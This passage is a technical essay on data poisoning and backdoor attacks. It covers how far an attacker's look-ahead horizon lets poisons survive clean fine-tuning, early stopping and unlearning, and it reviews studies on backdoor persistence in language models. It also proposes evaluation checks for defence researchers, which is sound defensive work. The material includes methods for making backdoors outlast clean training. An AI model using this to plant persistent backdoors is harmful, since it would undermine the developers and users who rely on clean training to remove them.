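Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on fine-tuning as well as on training from scratch. They trained a network for 100 epochs, crafted the poisons from its weights, and gave the victim the same weights to start from. About 25 poisons among 50,000 training images (0.05%) were enough for a 100% success rate. Feature collision did much worse, and failed unless the attacker also overlaid a faint copy of the target on every poison.

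When victims trained from scratch, 500 poisons succeeded only 40–90% of the time. Fine-tuning is easier to attack for at least two reasons. The attacker knows which weights the victim starts from, and fine-tuning is usually much shorter than training from scratch, so fewer later steps can undo each poison's effect. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages. It also measures success as soon as fine-tuning ends, so it doesn't show whether the attack would still work after further training on clean data.

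### A hundred clean steps in the quadratic example

Once the poisons are gone from the training data, there are no new pushes, and each step only shrinks the displacement already there. After $m$ clean steps, what remains in a direction with curvature $h$ is

$$\delta_{T+m} = (1-\alpha h)^m\, \delta_T.$$

In the example with one sharp and one flat direction, 100 clean steps at a learning rate of 0.1 leave less than 0.003% of the displacement along the sharp direction but 99% of the displacement along the flat one. The two-step attacker put almost all of its push into the sharp direction. The table shows how much poisons optimised over different horizons lower the adversarial loss before and after the clean phase.

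| Attacker's horizon | After 80,000 poisoned steps | After 100 more clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 100 steps | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.09 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 steps | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| 80,000 steps | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 80,000 steps and the clean phase | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An evaluator who tested the defence with the two-step poison would conclude that it removes 99.9% of the effect, but it removes only half the effect of the full-run poison. The two-step poison is 29% weaker than the full-run poison before the clean phase and more than 600 times weaker after it. Early stopping has the opposite effect in this example, because it ends training before the flat direction has responded.

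In the last row, the attacker plans for the defence. The resulting poison pushes almost entirely in the flat direction and loses only 1% of its effect. Without the defence, it is no stronger than the two-step poison, so an evaluator can't use an attack's success on undefended models to predict how well it will survive clean training.

The size of the error also depends on how much clean training the defender does. At a learning rate of 0.001, 100 clean steps barely reduce the poison's effect along either the sharp or the flat direction. The two-step poison keeps an effect of 0.91 and the full-run poison 1.35, so the defence looks weak against both. At a rate of 0.1, 80,000 clean steps remove almost all of the effect of both poisons. The two-step poison is most misleading when the clean phase is long enough to remove the effect along the sharp direction but too short to remove it along the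 flat one.

### Why real networks may differ

The contrast in the example depends on how strongly the flat direction affects the target. If the attacker's gradient in that direction were a hundred times smaller, at 0.00001, no poison could keep an effect above 0.01 after the clean phase. A test with the two-step poison would then correctly suggest that the defence works.

A two-step look-ahead doesn't inherently favour sharp directions, since it almost ignores curvature. It favours the sharp direction in the example only because the attacker's gradient is much larger there. If a real network's flat directions affect the target more, a two-step poison will also push the weights along them, and more of its effect will survive further training on clean data.

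Clean fine-tuning may also undo less of the poisoning than the example suggests. With the usual classification loss, curvature shrinks as a model becomes confident in the correct labels, so a direction that was sharp early in a MetaPoison victim's training may be nearly flat by the end. Further training on the same clean images might then remove little of any poison's effect, however many steps ahead the attacker looked.

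The example's assumption of constant curvature may be less of a problem here than for training from scratch. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that fine-tuning tends to leave a large model's weights close to the pre-trained solution. A quadratic approximation is more plausible over such a short distance, at least for large language models.

### Looking ahead through the clean phase

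An attacker who expects $m$ clean steps can measure the adversarial loss after them. The full gradient becomes

$$\nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t \, A_{t+1} \cdots A_T \, C_1 \cdots C_m \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{T+m}),$$

where the matrices $C_1$ to $C_m$ carry each push through the clean steps. The sum stops at step $T$ because no poisons appear after it. A truncated backward pass through the last $K$ steps therefore gives a gradient of exactly zero unless $K$ is larger than $m$.

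A short look-ahead is easier to adapt to this defence. The attacker can train a surrogate for two steps with poisons and then 100 without before measuring the adversarial loss, and so learn which pushes will fade. In the quadratic example, the resulting poison keeps an effect of 0.99 after the clean phase, as much as the poison optimised through all 80,100 steps. With only 50 clean steps in the look-ahead, the final effect is 0.20. This might work less well in a real network, because two steps of poisoning would have changed the adversarial loss by only about 0.0002 after 100 clean steps, and random variation between batches could hide a change that small.

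In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in federated learning, where many users train a shared model. In each round, a server sends the model to a few users, who train it on their own data and return new weights for the server to average. An attacker who controls one user can return weights that contain a backdoor, but later updates from honest users gradually erase it.

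The standard greedy attack optimises the backdoor for the current model without accounting for honest users' later training. The new attack simulates several steps of that training on the attacker's own clean data and differentiates through them. On CIFAR-10, the attacker took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds, and 1,500 rounds of honest training followed. In one example, the new attack's backdoor still worked 60% of the time at the end, compared with 20% for the greedy attack.

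The benefit of looking ahead varied between tasks. Over five runs, it raised the backdoor's average accuracy after the last malicious update from 48% to 74% on CIFAR-10 images spread unevenly among users, but only from 27% to 30% on a sentiment task.

Wen and colleagues also varied the look-ahead from 3 to 11 steps. Longer look-aheads implanted the backdoor faster, but a nine-step look-ahead left it strongest at the end of training. Measuring the adversarial loss only after the last simulated step, instead of after every step, implanted the backdoor more slowly but made it last longest. This supports the prediction that an attack lasts longer if the attacker accounts for later clean training.

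However, the attacker in this experiment sets the weights directly and sees the current model before each attack, and a data poisoner can do neither. The quadratic example predicts that a short look-ahead weakens attacks on this defence, but nobody appears to have tested this by running two data poisoning attacks that differ only in their horizon against the same clean fine-tuning.

### How much of a poison survives in language models

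*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines persistence as how well an attack keeps affecting a model under new conditions, including fine-tuning on clean data. In recent studies, persistence ranges from almost no survival to complete survival. These studies don't compare attacks with different horizons, but they show what else determines how much of an attack survives.

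Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They then continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success fell slowly from close to 100%, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisons into the earlier batches. With one mixture, success fell faster at first than with another, but was higher after 3,000 steps.

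Curves could cross like this if the poisons had moved the weights in several directions and those shifts faded at different rates. But the researchers tried only three mixtures and declined to say what caused the crossing.

In another experiment, all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning. Training on 100,000 clean examples then brought attack success close to zero. Much less data was enough when it directly contradicted the backdoor. For a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions answered in English cut success to below 30%. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, 2,000 such examples cut it to almost zero. Training on contradicting examples pushes the weights away from the backdoor, whereas ordinary clean data may only let the displacement fade. Placing a poison in a flat direction therefore protects it less against contradicting examples.

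The evidence does not show that alignment training reliably removes poisons. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings inconclusive. In one study they describe, poisons from pre-training survived both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to prefer the better of two answers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues' own work as further evidence that poisons survive. However, Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic alignment training, and their simulated version nearly removed the backdoor.

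Training settings also affect whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies backdoors in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. After 25 epochs of fine-tuning on 9,000 clean examples, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time at learning rates up to 0.00003. Only a rate of 0.0001 combined with strong weight decay removed it completely. The paper attributes the backdoor's persistence to the way triggered inputs cluster inside the model.

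The quadratic example suggests that weight decay may also help because it shrinks displacements in flat directions, which the training loss barely reduces. If the defender uses a weight decay of 0.1 during the 100 clean steps, the full-run poison keeps an effect of 0.26 instead of 0.70.

In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning weakened an attack on a small reasoning model, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. The model also got worse at ordinary benchmarks, so training longer to remove the rest of the attack might reduce its ability further.

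### When clean training preserves a backdoor

Further training on clean data can even strengthen a poison, which never happens in the quadratic example. To a first approximation, a clean training step strengthens a backdoor if the clean gradient is aligned with the backdoor's gradient, just as a step on well-aligned poisons lowers the adversarial loss. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses this approximation to study which backdoors survive when developers train a language model to act as an agent. In its tests, supervised fine-tuning reduced attack success the most, and some attacks survived reinforcement learning.

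*BadCLIP++* (2026), which presents an attack on models that match images with text, derives a bound on how much one step of training on clean data can weaken the attack's backdoor. It concludes that clean fine-tuning doesn't reduce the attack's success if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough.

Both analyses consider only one step of clean training, so they could have a short-horizon bias of their own. Even if the first clean step strengthens a backdoor, the thousandth may weaken it because the weights and gradients have changed by then. The agent study therefore also measures how well the backdoor persists after many updates.

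*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) gives experimental evidence that aligning a backdoor with the clean task can help it survive later fine-tuning. Its attack optimises the trigger for this alignment, and the backdoor kept 99–100% of its success through later fine-tuning on several models. In one test, fine-tuning a model on mathematics and programming reduced the attack's success to 67% and hurt the model's accuracy on its original sentiment task. Adding clean sentiment examples to the fine-tuning data brought accuracy back up to 88% and the attack's success to 100%.

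An attacker can therefore make a backdoor persist by designing for persistence directly, and may not need to differentiate through a long training run. The result also shows that a defender has to choose clean data carefully, since examples that restore a useful skill may also restore the backdoor.

### A theory with many curvatures

Real networks have a whole range of curvatures, not two. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, approximate the loss around a late checkpoint as quadratic and follow training for a further time $T$. A direction with curvature $\lambda$, rescaled to account for the optimiser, then responds in proportion to

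$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda},$$

which is the continuous-time version of the formula in the two-direction example. They divide the poison's effect on the weights into two parts:

$$\psi(T) = e^{-H_0T}\,\psi^{\text{in}} + \psi_f(T).$$

Here $H_0$ contains the curvatures, $\psi^{\text{in}}$ is the checkpoint's displacement due to earlier poisoning, and $\psi_f$ is the response to later poisons. The theory assumes that very flat directions are common, in the sense that the share of directions in which $1/\lambda$ exceeds $\tau$ falls only as a power of $\tau$ for large $\tau$.

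Under this assumption, the response to new poisons grows as a power of training time, $T^{\gamma}$, because longer training reaches flatter directions. The displacement caused by earlier poisoning shrinks only as a power of training time.

If the defender stops the poisoning and trains on clean data, the poison's effect should only shrink. If it shrinks as a power law, each further reduction would take longer. For example, if the effect fell with the square root of training time, halving it would take four times as much clean training, and quartering it would take sixteen times as much. A brief clean phase could therefore remove much of the effect but leave a remainder that is very hard to eliminate.

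The theory's empirical support is indirect. Halder and colleagues trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. They didn't measure the success of a targeted attack, and in their main experiments they didn't train the models further on clean text after the poisoned training. The damage grew as a non-integer power of the poison share, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. If the loss behaved smoothly around a well-defined minimum, doubling a small share of poison would instead quadruple the damage.

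Simulations confirmed the exponents the theory predicts for a simplified regression problem. For language models, the researchers measured the curvatures of one network with 168 million weights and found signs of the many flat directions the theory requires, although parts of the measurement were numerically unreliable. They also had to assume that training lasts about as long as the competing effects in their formula take to balance. They describe the connection to real language-model training as an open question.

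### Removing poisons after a first phase of training

Some defenders train a model, use it to look for suspicious examples, and remove them. If they find every poison and retrain from scratch, the poisons have no effect on the new model, so the attacker's horizon doesn't matter. If they instead continue training the poisoned model on the remaining data, the defence is another form of clean fine-tuning, and it could look stronger than it is because short-horizon bias weakened the attack.

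Finding every poisoned example is difficult. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, deleting 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining still didn't remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, also warn that undiscovered poisoned examples reintroduce the backdoor during retraining.

In the quadratic example, both attacks have a larger effect when the defence misses some poisons. Suppose the victim removes 80% of the poisons and trains for another 100 steps, while the remaining poisons supply a fifth of the original push. The two-step poison has an effect of 0.20 instead of 0.001, because the remaining pushes keep renewing the displacement in the sharp direction. The full-run poison has an effect of 0.84. Testing with the two-step poison therefore still overstates the defence's effectiveness, but by much less than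 when the victim removes all the poisons.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of known examples without full retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods, including continued training on the remaining clean data, and gave each the complete list of poisons. No method undid every type of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget. The targeted attack on images was gradient matching, which in effect looks one step ahead, so the results suggest that such poisons don't always vanish as easily as the two-step poison does in the quadratic example. *MUBox* (2025) also finds that success at removing poisons varies greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

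Other methods edit the weights directly. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the identified poisons. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster's version removed poisons more effectively and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%. Because these methods don't depend on further training to undo a displacement of the weights, a poison that relies on flat directions may have no special advantage against them.

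## How can an evaluator tell whether an attack looked too few steps ahead?

Suppose poisons optimised with a two-step look-ahead stop working once the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data. The defence may be good, or the attacker may have picked poisons whose effect fades. A poor optimiser, too few updates, or poisons that suit only the surrogate models could also explain the failure. To attribute the failure to the short horizon, an evaluator has to show that the attack succeeds with a longer horizon and everything else unchanged.

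### Guidance on adaptive attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model, but the definition also fits poisoning.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences against adversarial examples, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Researchers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Two of the paper's recommendations apply directly to the horizon. Evaluators should attack the whole defence rather than part of it, and they should check that the attacker's loss is a good proxy for success, because otherwise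 even a perfect optimiser can fail. MetaPoison's two-step loss is a doubtful proxy, since it stopped improving while the poisons were still getting better.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also suggests running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. With poisoning, this can overstate success because training is random. If three attacks each succeed on a target in 20% of runs, at least one will succeed about 49% of the time. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best attack on one set of victim models and then measuring its success on newly trained ones.

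### How defence papers choose their attacks

*SoK* reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences, and about 58% of them consider an adaptive attacker. Among the five attacks these papers use most, the newest is from 2021.

A recent example is *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which tests a defence of the same name on seven attacks. The defence compares every training image with a few that an expert has checked, by default 20 clean images and two poisons, and removes any that look more like the poisons than the clean ones. Han and colleagues took the settings for three of the attacks, including gradient matching, from an existing benchmark, and ran the four backdoor attacks using the original code with its default settings. They describe how an attacker might adapt to SAGE, for example by making the poisons less alike, but leave testing such adaptations to future work.

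Evaluators have good reasons to use fixed attacks. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the benchmark, found that small changes to an experiment could greatly change its result. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in a setting close to its original one, but 51% of the time when victims used a standard optimiser and data augmentation. If every defence paper designed its own attack, readers couldn't tell whether a better score came from the defence or from a weaker attack. Computing time is also limited, and the experiments in *SoK* took more than 170 days of it without computing gradients through a whole training run.

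Testing SAGE against poisons designed to escape detection is probably more urgent than testing it against a longer horizon, because on CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average before the victim trained. The number of trials is also a bigger concern than the horizon. Han and colleagues ran 20 per setting, and with no successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be about 14%.

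For defences that stop training early or add clean training, the horizon matters more, and an evaluator can check it in several ways.

### Trying much longer horizons

The most direct check is to craft poisons with $K$ set to 2, 20, 200, 2,000 and so on, and to test each group of poisons on defended victims. The values have to cover several orders of magnitude because a smaller increase in $K$ may barely change the result. In the earlier example with one sharp and one flat direction, raising $K$ from 2 to 12 increases the effect remaining after 100 clean steps only from 0.001 to 0.002, compared with 0.70 for the full-run poison.

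*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes a starker case in which short unrolls give a gradient of the wrong sign on a toy problem with one adjustable value. Optimisation failed with 1 and 10 steps and moved in the right direction with 100. Someone who tested only up to 10 steps would have concluded that a longer horizon doesn't help.

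The longest horizon takes most of the computation. By the earlier count, 60 updates on 24 surrogates take about 2,900 epochs of training at $K = 400$ and 288,000 at $K = 40{,}000$. An evaluator who keeps computation equal across horizons must therefore give the long-horizon attack fewer updates, which may hide its advantage.

A flat result can mislead in other ways too. Vuorio and colleagues warn that truncation bias does not necessarily fall steadily as the window grows. Gradients through long training runs may also be too erratic to use, so the evaluator should first run Engstrom and colleagues' smoothness test.

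### Measuring the angle between gradients

The evaluator can compute the exact metagradient $g$ with REPLAY on a short training run and measure the angle $\varphi$ between it and the attacker's $K$-step estimate $\tilde g$. Both gradients must use the same poisons. Clarke and colleagues made a similar comparison for learning-rate tuning, but only at the first update, because the two methods no longer had the same settings after that.

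The exact gradient must also be the gradient of the loss after the defence. The table gives the angles in the two-direction example for a victim that trains for 80,000 steps.

| Steps the attacker looks ahead | Angle with no defence | Angle with 100 clean steps added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 89.9° |
| 100 | 44° | 89.4° |
| 1,000 | 40° | 85° |
| 10,000 | 13° | 58° |
| 80,000 | 0° | 45° |

The two-step gradient is a usable guide when the victim is undefended, but it is almost useless when the victim fine-tunes on clean data. In that case, even the full-run gradient is 45 degrees off if the attacker ignores the clean phase.

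In a real network, random variation between training runs also widens the angle. Suppose exact gradients from two runs with different starting weights have a cosine of 0.25. Each then has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ with the average gradient over all possible runs, so even a perfect estimate of that average would have a cosine of only 0.5 with a single run's gradient. The evaluator should therefore first measure the angle between exact gradients from different runs, and average over several runs. With 1.5 million pixel values, two unrelated gradients typically have an absolute cosine below 0.001, so chance agreement is negligible.

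If REPLAY is impractical, forward-mode differentiation can follow a single direction of change through training. Following $\tilde g$ gives $g \cdot \tilde g$. For a random direction $v$ with independent standard normal entries, the average of $(g \cdot v)^2$ is $\|g\|^2$, so the square root of the average over 50 such directions estimates $\|g\|$ to within about 10%. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) proposes an unbiased gradient estimate based on the same idea.

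A large angle shows that the gradient is biased, but the finished attack may still be strong. Some of Clarke and colleagues' approximate gradients had large average errors, yet their tuner did nearly as well as one that used exact gradients over the same short window. The angle can also change as the poisons improve, so measuring it once at the start isn't enough.

### Retraining on slightly changed poisons

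The evaluator can also test a gradient's predictions without assuming that any gradient is correct. They shift the poisons by a small amount $\Delta$, retrain the victim, apply the defence, and compare the measured change in adversarial loss with the predicted change, $\tilde g \cdot \Delta$.

It is better to move the poisons a fixed distance against $\tilde g$, and then the same distance against $g$, than to shift them at random. Among 1.5 million pixel values, almost any random direction has a negligible effect. If the shifts are small enough, moving against $\tilde g$ should lower the loss $\cos\varphi$ times as much as moving against $g$. If neither shift lowers the loss as predicted, the shift was too large or the loss surface too rough, and the test gives no information about the horizon.

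Noise is the main difficulty. *f-INE* (2025) shows that the loss on a single test example, which is what a targeted attack depends on, varies significantly between training runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out what this does to a comparison of predictions with retrained models. If $\rho$ is the true correlation, $\lambda$ the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, and $R$ the number of retrainings averaged for each change to the data, the measured correlation is

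$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small network on CIFAR-10. A perfect prediction method would therefore score 0.48 with one retraining per change and 0.77 with five. They measured this by retraining on random subsets of the data, and small pixel changes would probably give a weaker signal. They propose estimating the noise from as few as two retrainings per change and correcting for it.

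An evaluator can also remove the noise by using the same starting weights and batch order every time. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did this with exact metagradients. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, one such gradient predicts the effect of removing any subset, so most of the computation goes into retraining. But fixing the randomness tests the prediction for only one model, and a poisoner needs it to hold for models they have never seen, so the evaluator has to repeat the test with several starting points.

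### Adding the defence to the look-ahead

Tramèr and colleagues' advice to attack the whole defence suggests using the look-ahead described earlier, which continues through the defender's clean steps. This check takes the least compute: with two poisoned steps and 100 clean ones, it covers 102 steps instead of tens of thousands.

Validation stopping is harder to include because the stopping point jumps between training steps as the poisons change. Tramèr and colleagues describe handling parts of a defence that an attacker can't differentiate by running the real defence in the forward pass and using a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Here the attacker could find the actual stopping point in each round and treat it as fixed while differentiating.

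If the attack now succeeds, the defence's earlier score depended on an attacker who measured the loss too soon. If it still fails, the defence may work, or the remaining effect may be too small to detect. The attacker may also have guessed the defender's learning rate or number of steps wrongly, so the evaluator should try several values of each.

### A controlled experiment

None of these checks alone separates the effect of the horizon from the other things that make an attack strong. The closest comparisons, by Clarke and colleagues and by Thrush and colleagues, used different numbers of updates for short and long horizons.

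An experiment could compare a short-horizon attacker with a full-horizon one, giving each 500 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images to poison, pixel changes of at most 8, the same 100 targets, eight surrogates and 60 updates. In each round, both would train new surrogates from random weights on their current poisons, for 12 epochs of 200 steps. The short-horizon attacker would start two-step look-aheads throughout these runs, so that every poison gets a gradient. The full-horizon attacker would measure the adversarial loss at the end and differentiate through all 2,400 steps. Surrogates and victims would both use a smoothed training procedure, so that gradients through the full run are usable.

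The evaluator then trains new victims with no defence, with early stopping, and with clean fine-tuning. If $S$ is an attack's success rate, the quantity of interest is

$$D = \big(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{short}}\big)_{\text{defended}} - \big(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{short}}\big)_{\text{undefended}}.$$

The evaluator subtracts the undefended gap because a longer horizon may make the attack stronger with or without the defence. A positive $D$ means the short-horizon attack makes the defence look better than it is. If the evaluator uses the drop in adversarial loss instead of the success rate, $D$ in the two-direction example is 0.29 for 100 clean steps and −0.70 for stopping after 100 steps. Recording the loss is also useful in a real experiment, because a success rate near 100% can barely rise even if the attack gets stronger.

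The full-horizon attack would take about 23,000 epochs per target, including REPLAY's reruns. At the speed Huang and colleagues reported for MetaPoison, all 100 targets would take roughly 65 days on one GPU. Even then, if each success rate is near 50% and comes from 100 independent trials, $D$ has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Using the same targets for both attacks should reduce that error.

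To detect overfitting to the surrogates, the evaluator adds victims that reuse a surrogate's starting weights and batch order. The results would then point to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The full-horizon attack does better on new victims, and by more when they are defended | Horizon bias flatters the defence |
| The full-horizon attack does better by about the same amount on all new victims | The short horizon weakens the attack but doesn't distort the test of the defence |
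| The full-horizon attack does better only on victims that share a surrogate's starting weights and batch order | Overfitting to the surrogates |
| The full-horizon attack does worse even on those victims | Unusable gradients or too few updates |
| The full-horizon attack does worse only when victims stop early | The attacker planned for a longer run |

The evaluator can test whether the attacker measured the loss too early, before the defence had acted, by adding the clean phase to the short attack's look-ahead. If this closes most of the gap after fine-tuning, measuring too early was the mistake. If the attack is instead overfitting to its surrogates, using more surrogates should shrink the gap between familiar and new victims.

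If both attacks do equally well, the training run may have been too short to show a difference. In the two-direction example, the full-run poison is only 2% stronger than the two-step poison after 2,400 steps, but 18% stronger after 10,000 and 41% stronger after 80,000. The evaluator should repeat the experiment with longer runs to see whether the gap grows.
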